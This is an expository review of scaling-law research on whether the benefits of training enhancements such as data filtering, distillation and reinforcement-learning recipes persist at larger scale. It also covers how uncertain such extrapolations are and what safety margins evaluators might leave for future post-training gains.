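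Filtering is the simplest way to improve data, but it reduces the supply. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web and used an existing model to select the 10% whose captions best matched their images.

After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its 12.8 million pairs about 35 times, while the other model had seen each of its pairs three or four times.

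Their law describes how a pair loses value with repetition. For a model that has seen n samples, the error is

y = a·n^b + d

where d is the irreducible error and b is negative. A more negative b means more useful data. It was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. With each repetition, b moves closer to zero:

b after k repetitions = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

The constant τ is the number of repetitions that halves the data's usefulness. After about four passes, the best tenth of the data was less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth.

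Goyal and colleagues fitted b and τ to each tenth separately, and could then calculate the curve for any mixture of tenths without training on it. For one common image-recognition test, the law predicted that the best choice was the top 10% of the data for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Real training runs showed the same shift towards looser filtering.

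More compute does harm only because it repeats the same pairs. With a pool ten times larger, the same filter would leave ten times as many pairs, and the researchers expect the crossing to come at a much higher compute. A forecast of a filter's benefit based on compute alone is therefore valid for only one pool size.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which Forethought cites, provides some evidence of the same reversal in language models. But text models usually repeat their data far less often than CLIP models do, so the crossing point for images is weak evidence of where it would fall for text.

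### When does a teacher stop helping?

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. At each point in the text, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single actual next token used in ordinary training.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their law predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training text matter only through their effect on that loss. When they fitted the law to students with losses above 2.3 and used it to predict the losses of better students, the error was about 1% or less.

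Distillation beat training the student model directly on text only up to a certain amount of text or compute, and this threshold rose with the student's size. A more capable teacher can also produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it.

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher to produce one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. The CEG for the same student can therefore be above or below 1, depending on whether the compute used to train the teacher is counted.

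A 1% error is small for a single model but large near the threshold, where the two methods give almost the same loss. So the law is more reliable for showing that a crossing exists than for locating it. The threshold also rises with the student's size, so a developer who increases both the student's size and its training text may take much longer to reach it than one who only adds text.

### Which limit does the change relieve?

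These cases suggest a rule: the benefit of an enhancement changes with scale if the enhancement relieves a limit that itself tightens or loosens with scale. Some cases fit it better than others:

| Change | Limit it relieves | What happens to the limit | What happens to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice instead of Kaplan's | too little text for the model's size | tightens, since the old advice adds text too slowly | grows at large compute |
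| Strict filtering, fixed pool | poor data taking up training time | gives way to a shortage of fresh data | shrinks, then becomes harm |
| Distillation, fixed student | too little information in the training text | loosens as text is added | shrinks to nothing |
| More experts, fixed text | too few parameters for the compute | loosens, as text becomes the scarcer resource | shrinks |
| More experts, text growing too | too few parameters for the compute | remains | grows |
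| Transformer instead of LSTM | probably the LSTM's fixed memory | unknown | grows |
| Later transformer refinements | no obvious limit tied to scale | – | nearly constant |

Kaplan's advice, filtering and distillation fit well because in each case the limit depends on a countable quantity, such as tokens per parameter or the number of times the same data is repeated. Changing that quantity should move the point where the curves cross.

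The rule only partly explains the results for mixture of experts. It explains why the benefit would shrink as models grow if the amount of training text stayed fixed. If the text grows too and the shortage of parameters persists, the benefit should stay constant, but both recent studies found that it grows.

The rule is little more than a guess for the LSTM. Larger models trained on more text may be able to use longer-range connections that an LSTM's memory cannot hold. But a wider LSTM also has a larger memory, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test whether memory is the cause. They could test this by repeating the comparison with shorter and longer stretches of text and checking whether the difference between the exponents changes.

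The later refinements and Muon fit this explanation, because neither relieves an obvious limit tied to scale and both have a roughly constant benefit. This is only weak support, because people can usually think of a limit after seeing a benefit grow. For example, better normalization makes training more stable, which could matter much more in very large models than in ones with 29 million parameters.

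The rule is most useful for designing the small runs. To forecast how a filter will affect a large run that repeats its data ten times, a developer should shrink the data pool along with the compute, so that the small runs also repeat their data ten times. Goyal and colleagues leave open whether the constants for a given quality of data stay the same when the pool grows 100-fold, so the developer would still need to test pools of several sizes.

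## Can the payoff of a reinforcement-learning recipe be predicted from smaller runs?

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they have used it to teach newer models to reason at length without a special prompt. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A recipe is the full set of choices behind such a run, including the update formula, the number of attempts per problem and the maximum answer length.

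A "smaller run" can be a shorter run on the same model or a run on a smaller model. The two require different forecasts, and researchers have tested forecasts from shorter runs much more thoroughly.

### A law with a ceiling

The score here is the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 100% and often levels off far below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on finding out how such curves behave. They use an S-shaped law:

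R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling on the score. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the recipe has achieved half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Together, C_mid and B describe how quickly a recipe approaches its ceiling.

A power law, R = A − D/C^B, works badly because it matches the S-curve only well beyond the midpoint. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its score on held-out problems levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the S-curve gave 64.5% from either starting point.

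The S-curve fitted to the first half of that run also predicted the second half closely. This was a fairly easy test because, according to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, leaving a rise of at most about 3 points to predict. A second test used Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The curve was fitted to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made about 90% of its gain, and the prediction held up to 45,000.

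### Which choices raise the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues compared recipes on the 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. They first changed one choice at a time in a common starting recipe, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treated differences of less than 2 points as noise.

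| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% to 61% in the starting recipe, no clear change in ScaleRL | little change in ScaleRL |
| CISPO, a different formula for the updates | much higher in the starting recipe, no clear change in ScaleRL | B rises from 1.77 to 2.01 in ScaleRL |
| Passing each update at once to the machines that write answers | slightly higher | much faster |
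| Different ways of normalizing rewards | no clear change | little change |
| Room for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61.0% to 64.5% | slower: midpoint moves from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 61.0% to 64.5% | slower: midpoint moves from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours |

A recipe's ceiling depends on how its parts work together. Precise arithmetic raised the starting recipe's ceiling by 9 points, but removing it from ScaleRL made no clear difference, presumably because ScaleRL's other parts already prevented the errors it corrects. The benefits of the transformer refinements overlapped in the same way. However, precise arithmetic helped again when Khatri and colleagues trained Scout, a larger model, so a developer who had dropped it after the test on the smaller model would have missed that benefit.

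### When the faster recipe has the lower ceiling

The published constants for short and long answers show how a brief comparison can pick the wrong recipe. Suppose both runs start from a score of 30%:

| GPU-hours | Up to 14,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 34.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 41.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| 35,000 | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

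At 4,000 GPU-hours, the length of the first-stage comparisons, the short-answer recipe leads by almost 18 points. The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. (With a starting score of 20% or 40%, they would cross at about 40,000 or 28,000.)

The CEG changes even more if one counts only the compute for reinforcement learning. The long-answer recipe needs three times as much compute as the short-answer recipe to reach 57.9%, so its CEG there is about a third. The long-answer recipe's CEG becomes infinite above 61%, which is the short-answer recipe's ceiling.

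The long-answer recipe's fitted ceiling is 3.5 points higher. If each fitted ceiling could be off by 1.5 points, the true advantage could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5 points. The long-answer recipe would still have the higher ceiling, but the size of its advantage is poorly known even after runs this long.

### How little the early part of a run reveals

Far below the midpoint, the law is approximately

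R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

A recipe with a higher ceiling can have almost the same early scores as one with a lower ceiling if its midpoint is later. For example, the long-answer recipe has a ceiling of 64.5%. The curve for an invented recipe with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 15,300 GPU-hours and a B of 1.80 stays within 0.3 points of the long-answer curve from 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues measured each score with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, which can leave a standard error of up to 0.4 points from chance. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the curves predict 64% for the long-answer recipe and 78% for the invented one.

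A developer can measure the ceiling only after the run passes the midpoint of this curve. The gain from each doubling of compute is largest around the midpoint, so the developer should distrust any fitted ceiling until that gain has clearly begun to shrink.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* when they trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, so a forecaster at that point would have had no good way to choose between them. When training continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

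For the same reason, a straight line is weak evidence that a recipe has no ceiling. The middle of an S-curve also looks straight. Meta reported a straight line for its Muse Spark model in 2026, when scores on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Two further problems don't show up in the fit. First, training can break down. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. Runs typically failed once this happened to 10–15% of answers, so that share is a better warning than the score. Second, the law describes performance only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their score on held-out training problems was still rising. Cheng and colleagues likewise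 found their extrapolations reliable in mathematics but much less so in coding and planning.

### Do larger models gain more from the same recipe?

None of this says what a recipe would do for a larger model, which has its own starting score, speed and ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one recipe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on mathematics problems and measured the error rate L on 500 held-out ones. Their law is

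ln L = −k(N)·ln C + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and k is the learning efficiency, or how fast the error rate falls as compute C grows. It rises with model size but approaches a limit, K. N₀ is the size at which k reaches half that limit, and E(N) sets the height of each model's line. For models without earlier instruction training, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, which implies:

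| Parameters | Learning efficiency k | Fall in the error rate from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| Limit | 0.152 | 30% |

The percentages are relative, so a 25% fall takes an error rate of 60% to 45%. Tan and colleagues report that the predicted efficiency for 72 billion parameters closely matched the real run. Larger models gain more per unit of compute by this measure, but with diminishing returns. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one at first because it can take more than twice as many training steps.

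The test is encouraging but narrow. The law has no formula for E(N), so it predicts how fast a new model will improve but not what it will score. It also puts no limit on improvement, so extrapolating far enough would take the error rate to zero. Only one Qwen model was larger than 32 billion parameters, which makes the levelling off uncertain. For the instruction-trained models, the researchers estimated N₀ at 17 or 28 billion, depending on how they fitted the law. They also used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. In the optimizer studies, settings carried over unchanged from small models made a constant benefit appear to shrink, and the same could have happened here.

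The gains depend on more than the starting model's size. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the limit was lower. According to the fitted constants, the 70-billion-parameter Llama improves about as fast as an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model with 26 billion parameters would. The gains were confined to mathematics. Scores on code and science hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

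In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, Scout had a ceiling of 71%, compared with 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with ScaleRL at its standard settings. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from size.

### Size or pretraining?

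Larger models usually also get more pretraining compute. To separate the effects of size and pretraining compute, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used small language models that play chess. They stopped pretraining models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters at different points, then used reinforcement learning to train each version to solve chess puzzles, for 36 runs in all.

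Few of these runs lasted long enough to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line in log compute:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score very reliably. The gain per tenfold increase depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens, whose effect was about twice that of model size. At a fixed number of tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster.

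Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a text model with a billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics starting from 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The results support a role for pretraining data, but they can't measure the role of model size because the experiment used only one size.

They also held out each chess model size in turn and predicted its runs from the other three. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. Only the largest required extrapolating to a bigger model, and it was just 3.4 times the size of the next largest.

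### From one recipe's gain to the gap between two

These studies measure how much one recipe improves models of different sizes. There is much less evidence on how the gap between recipes changes with model size, which a developer needs to know to choose between them. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a new recipe with baselines on Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The new recipe raised the score on single attempts at every size. When models had several attempts at each problem, its advantage was larger at 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the smaller models did slightly worse on two of the benchmarks. The trend favours larger models, but the paper covers only one model family and does not fit a scaling law that could extrapolate the trend.

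A gap between two recipes in small runs can also reflect settings that suit only small runs. When Tan and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 32, fewer attempts worked better at small compute budgets and more attempts worked better at large ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise finds that the best number rises predictably with the compute budget and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from varying the number between 8 and 32, but they kept the total batch size the same, so more attempts meant fewer problems in each batch. A fair comparison of two recipes therefore requires choosing the number of attempts separately for each recipe and compute budget.

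## How uncertain is a forecast beyond the measured sizes?

The held-out tests that came closest to checking an enhancement's benefit reached 4 to about 30 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. Forecasters extrapolate much further. Chen and colleagues projected the benefit of adding layers during training to more than 8,000 times the compute of their own test, and the estimate of transformers' benefit over LSTMs covers about five orders of magnitude. Forecasts that far out can fail because the fitted numbers are slightly off, the curve has the wrong shape, or developers have changed the baseline in the meantime.

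### Small errors in the exponents

Suppose a developer has fitted an exponent of 0.050 for the baseline and 0.052 for the enhanced models, with an error of 0.003 either way on the second. The CEG is 2 at the largest measured run, and E is zero on both curves. If C counts compute in multiples of that run, then

CEG = 2·C^(β/α − 1)

The forecast for 10,000 times the compute takes three steps:

1. The ratio of the exponents is 0.052/0.050 = 1.04, so the power of C is 0.04.
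2. The CEG grows by a factor of 10,000^0.04, or about 1.45.
3. Multiplying by 2 gives a forecast of about 2.9.

If β is 0.049, the power is −0.02 and the CEG falls to about 1.7, but if β is 0.055, the power is 0.10 and the CEG rises to about 5.0. So the developer can't tell whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model scale.

| Compute, relative to the largest run | Forecast CEG | Range |
|---|---|---|
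| 10× | 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| 100× | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| 10,000× | 2.9 | 1.7 to 5.0 |

If 0.003 is a standard error, these ranges should contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. A 95% range at 10,000 times the compute runs from about 1 (no benefit) to 8.5.

Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the CEG of 2 at the largest run as exact. A fitted line is most certain near the middle of its data, and an error in its slope tilts it around that point. If the middle is at a hundredth of the largest run's compute and the CEG is well known only there, the slope error builds up over six orders of magnitude instead of four, and the range widens to about 1.3 to 6.6.

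### Why the gap is harder to measure than the curves

An error of 0.003 in an exponent changes the predicted loss at 10,000 times the compute by only 2.8%, but the enhanced model's predicted loss is just 5.2% below the baseline's. If both exponents have independent errors of 0.003, the error in this gap is about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. Converting the gap to compute makes the error larger. With an exponent of 0.05, an error of 1% in the relative loss changes the CEG by about 22%.

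Paired runs help because the two models can share much of their luck. If both see the same text in the same order and take the same test, an unusually easy test lowers both losses. For two exponents with equal errors σ and correlation r, the error in their difference is σ·√(2(1 − r)). In the example, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Error in β − α | Range of the CEG at 10,000× |
|---|---|---|
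| 0 | 0.0042 | 1.3 to 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.0030 | 1.7 to 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0013 | 2.3 to 3.7 |

A developer has to measure this correlation, for example by repeating a few pairs with new random initializations. It may be high for a small change to the data and low for a new architecture, whose parameters don't correspond to the baseline's. Pairing also doesn't correct for a learning rate that suits only one of the two models.

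Pairing answers by question also reduces the uncertainty of a gain in benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly without a prompt and 66% with it. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the 6-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points. If the prompt changed 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, the paired standard error is only about 1.7 points, because the other 86% of the questions contribute nothing to the gain. Readers can't calculate this smaller error when evaluators publish only the two totals.

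### Bends that small models do not reveal

All these ranges assume that the power law continues. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one change, or "break", it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or error rate and x is the scale. (The letters are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) A break occurs at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. The exponent is c₀ well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ well above d. If c₀ and c₀ + c₁ have opposite signs, the formula can also describe results that get worse before they get better. Each further break adds three constants.

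Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones by extrapolating published results. It gave the best extrapolation on about 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. This is good evidence that real curves bend, but it doesn't show that anyone can foresee a bend. Suppose a fairly sharp break, with f = 0.25, raises the exponent by 0.05 at ten times the compute of the largest run. At the largest run itself, the break changes the loss above a by about one part in a million. No measurement could detect that change, so refitting the data, even a thousand times, would not reveal the break.

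Even a small break matters for an enhancement. In the worked example, if the enhanced exponent drops from 0.052 to 0.048 at 100 times the largest run, the CEG stops rising at 2.4 and falls back to 2.0 at 10,000 times the largest run.

Bends also occur within a single training run. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that the loss falls quickly at first and then its decline abruptly slows, tracing two straight lines on logarithmic axes. Larger models reach this slowdown at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. If an enhancement delays the slowdown, short runs that stop after the model without it has slowed, but before the model with it has, would exaggerate the enhancement's lasting benefit.

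Benchmark scores can bend more sharply than loss. Wu and Lo use an MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics to show how a score can fall as models improve. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without "doesn't". A slightly better model has learned more physics but still doesn't account for the negation, so it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. They compare the temporary decline on easy questions to double descent, in which a growing network first overfits its training data and later finds solutions that also work on new data.

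If the baseline's score falls and then rises as compute grows, two or more amounts of compute give the same score, so C′ is no longer a single number and the CEG is not well defined. An enhancement tested where the score is falling may also look valuable only because it fixes a mistake that larger models avoid without it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 benchmark tasks and found that scores scaled predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge. Measuring loss on a different validation text, an apparently harmless choice, could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

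The 39% is probably too pessimistic for someone studying large models, because a regular S-curve can look trendless when it includes small models that score at chance. But forecasting an enhancement's benefit requires predictable curves for both the baseline and the enhanced model, so such a forecast could work for at most 39% of the tasks in a set like this one.

### A law that failed outside its range

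The best-known failed extrapolation in this field concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. The refitted law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a power of 0.51. The table compares the sizes that the two laws recommend, ignoring small differences in how the studies counted parameters. The last column uses the refitted law to calculate how much loss the older advice adds:

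| Training compute (FLOP) | Best size, Kaplan and colleagues | Best size, refitted law | Extra loss from the older advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50 million | 81 million | 0.02 |
| 10^19 | 270 million | 260 million | less than 0.001 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 850 million | 0.01 |
| 10^22 | 42 billion | 9 billion | 0.05 |
| 5.8 × 10^23 (used for Chinchilla) | 800 billion | 72 billion | 0.06 |

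The laws recommend the same model size near 10^19 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP, about where the older measurements ended, the recommended sizes still differ by less than a factor of two, and few experiments at that scale would have detected an extra loss of 0.01. At the compute used to train Chinchilla, the recommended sizes differ by a factor of eleven.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result on two collections of text and then removed the possible causes one at a time. Three mattered:

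- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model.
- The warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was too long for small models and took up much of their short runs.
- The optimizer's settings did not change with model size.

With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had blamed a different cause, the way the learning rate fell during training. Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential.

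The three errors affected the smallest models most, so they changed the slope of the whole curve. The curve still fitted its own data well. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would have given the same slope, with a narrow error bar around the wrong exponent. The dispute over whether Muon's advantage fades in larger models concerns the same kind of mistake.

A published confidence interval can be too narrow even as a measure of statistical error alone. One of the three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published interval was at least about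 35 times too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.51, far outside that interval.

### When the baseline changes

A correct curve can also go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

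Under a standard scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the loss above E, so if compute grows by a constant factor every year, the loss falls by less each year.

Extending the old trend from February to November 2026 would have given a predicted loss about 0.10 too high. If the predicted loss were 0.9 and the actual loss 0.8, with an exponent of 0.05 and E at zero, that error would be equivalent to a roughly tenfold difference in compute, which is larger than the gain from most of the enhancements in the earlier sections.

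But Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release date rather than compute, so the break doesn't refute any law that relates loss to compute. OpenAI may have moved faster along an existing curve or found a better one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute within a few months. That is plausible and doesn't require a new scaling law. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need the training compute of each model and, ideally, a few small models trained with the old and new recipes.

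Part of the break could come from the measurement. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the losses may not be corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the ratio between the two slopes. It could not by itself have caused a sharp drop in 2026. The post also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artifact, which it considers possible but unlikely, although the test text is small.

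Ability followed a different timetable from loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, lists figures that show how much such a forecast can miss. The scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

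| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Along a line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rises 10 points for a 0.028 drop in loss. The line predicts a score of about 128 for o3, 21 points below its actual score. A forecaster who predicted loss from compute, and then score from loss, would have predicted o3's loss almost perfectly but underestimated its score.

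Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several capability measures began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. In 2026, the loss began to fall quickly, but two broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest the reason may be that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work on a problem, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between this skill and raw prediction.

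A new recipe's effect on the forecast depends on how it interacts with the enhancement. If the recipe has the same effect as ten times the compute, both with and without the enhancement, the two curves shift together. In the worked example, the forecast CEG then rises only from 2.9 to about 3.2, because the gap changes slowly with scale. The gain in points could still change a lot, since both models move along the S-curve. If the new recipe already includes what the enhancement used to add, as reasoning models do with chain of thought, the old CEG may be useless. Measuring one pair of models with the newest recipe, with and without the enhancement, is an inexpensive way to check whether the gap still matches the old curves.

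### Reporting a range

A single number such as 2.9 hides most of this. A more honest forecast takes four steps:

1. Resample the training runs at random, keeping each pair together, then refit both curves and recalculate the CEG. Several hundred repetitions give a range for the fitting error.
2. Repeat this with several plausible curve forms, including one with equal exponents and one with different irreducible losses.
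3. Drop the forms that fail a hold-out test of the gap.
4. Report the whole range across the remaining forms, with the target compute and the definition of the CEG.

Resampling is crude when there are only five sizes, because a sample may leave out the largest pair, which is the most informative. Removing one size at a time is a useful check.

Curve forms can matter as much as noise. All the curves in this table give a CEG of 2 at the largest measured run, with a baseline exponent of 0.05:

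| Form of the enhanced curve | CEG at 100× | CEG at 10,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Same exponent as the baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponent of 0.052 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Exponent of 0.052, falling to 0.048 at 100× | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Same exponent, but levelling off at a loss 3% higher | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The 3% is relative to the baseline's loss at the largest run. Combined with the fitting error in the second row, it widens the forecast from 2.9 to a range of 1.4 to 5. A hold-out test might eliminate the uncertainty in the last row, but it can't eliminate that in the third, because the break lies beyond the data.

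Epoch AI used a similar approach to test whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted several forms of trend and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, but a single straight line did best on the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML test. Because the measures disagreed, a forecaster who had used only one would have been overconfident.

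The error in a hold-out test also gives a rough idea of how far to trust a longer extrapolation. If a forecast of the CEG at ten times the compute is off by 10% because the slope is wrong, the forecast at 10,000 times the compute will be off by 46% (1.1^4 ≈ 1.46). This is a minimum, because it leaves out bends in the trend and changes to the training recipe.

### How much margin should a safety evaluator leave?

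An evaluator can usually test today's prompts and tools on the finished model, so their benefit doesn't have to be extrapolated from another size. The safety margin that Davidson and colleagues recommended therefore has to cover only what people invent after the release. Their survey led to an attempt to estimate that margin.

Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They took the CEGs from the 2023 survey, added more techniques and sorted them all into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for further training. They then adjusted each figure to represent an "average task". For example, they gave WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser, a CEG of 20 for answering questions, but lowered it to 8 because they thought it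 was less helpful for other tasks.

Techniques overlap, so multiplying all the CEGs would exaggerate the total. Lifland and colleagues ranked the five groups from the highest CEG, G₁, to the lowest, G₅, and gave each lower one less weight:

total CEG = G₁ · G₂^M · G₃^(M²) · G₄^(M³) · G₅^(M⁴)

M is a constant between 0 and 1 that represents how well the groups combine. Its value was set at 0.6, partly by judgment. By late 2023, the five group totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into about 45,000. With M at 0.3, the total would be about 1,200, and with M at 0.8, about 2.4 million.

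In a fit over time, the total CEG grew tenfold (one order of magnitude) a year. For values of M from 0.3 to 0.8, the growth ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. The researchers ask readers not to take the number too seriously and describe the write-up as context for later experiments.

Here is what such a trend would mean for a margin. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has an S-curve with a slope of 1, like the invented benchmark in the first section, and the evaluator wants the model to stay below 50%:

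| Growth in total CEG (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after one year, if the model scores 20% today | 31% | 40% | 55% |
| Score after two years | 45% | 65% | 86% |
| Highest score today that stays below 50% for one year | 35% | 27% | 17% |

Whether a model that scores 20% today is forecast to cross the line within a year depends only on the choice of M. If crossing it would be much worse than delaying a harmless model, the evaluator should use the last column rather than the middle one.

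The forecast barely accounts for scale, because it uses one CEG for each technique, whatever the size of the model researchers tested it on. For chain of thought, Lifland and colleagues chose about 3, which is between the survey's two sets of estimates. Using a single value hides the differences between model families and tasks that a forecast needs to account for. They list the base model's compute as a limitation and cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gains less from further training than GPT-3.5 does, but their formula doesn't include the base model's compute.

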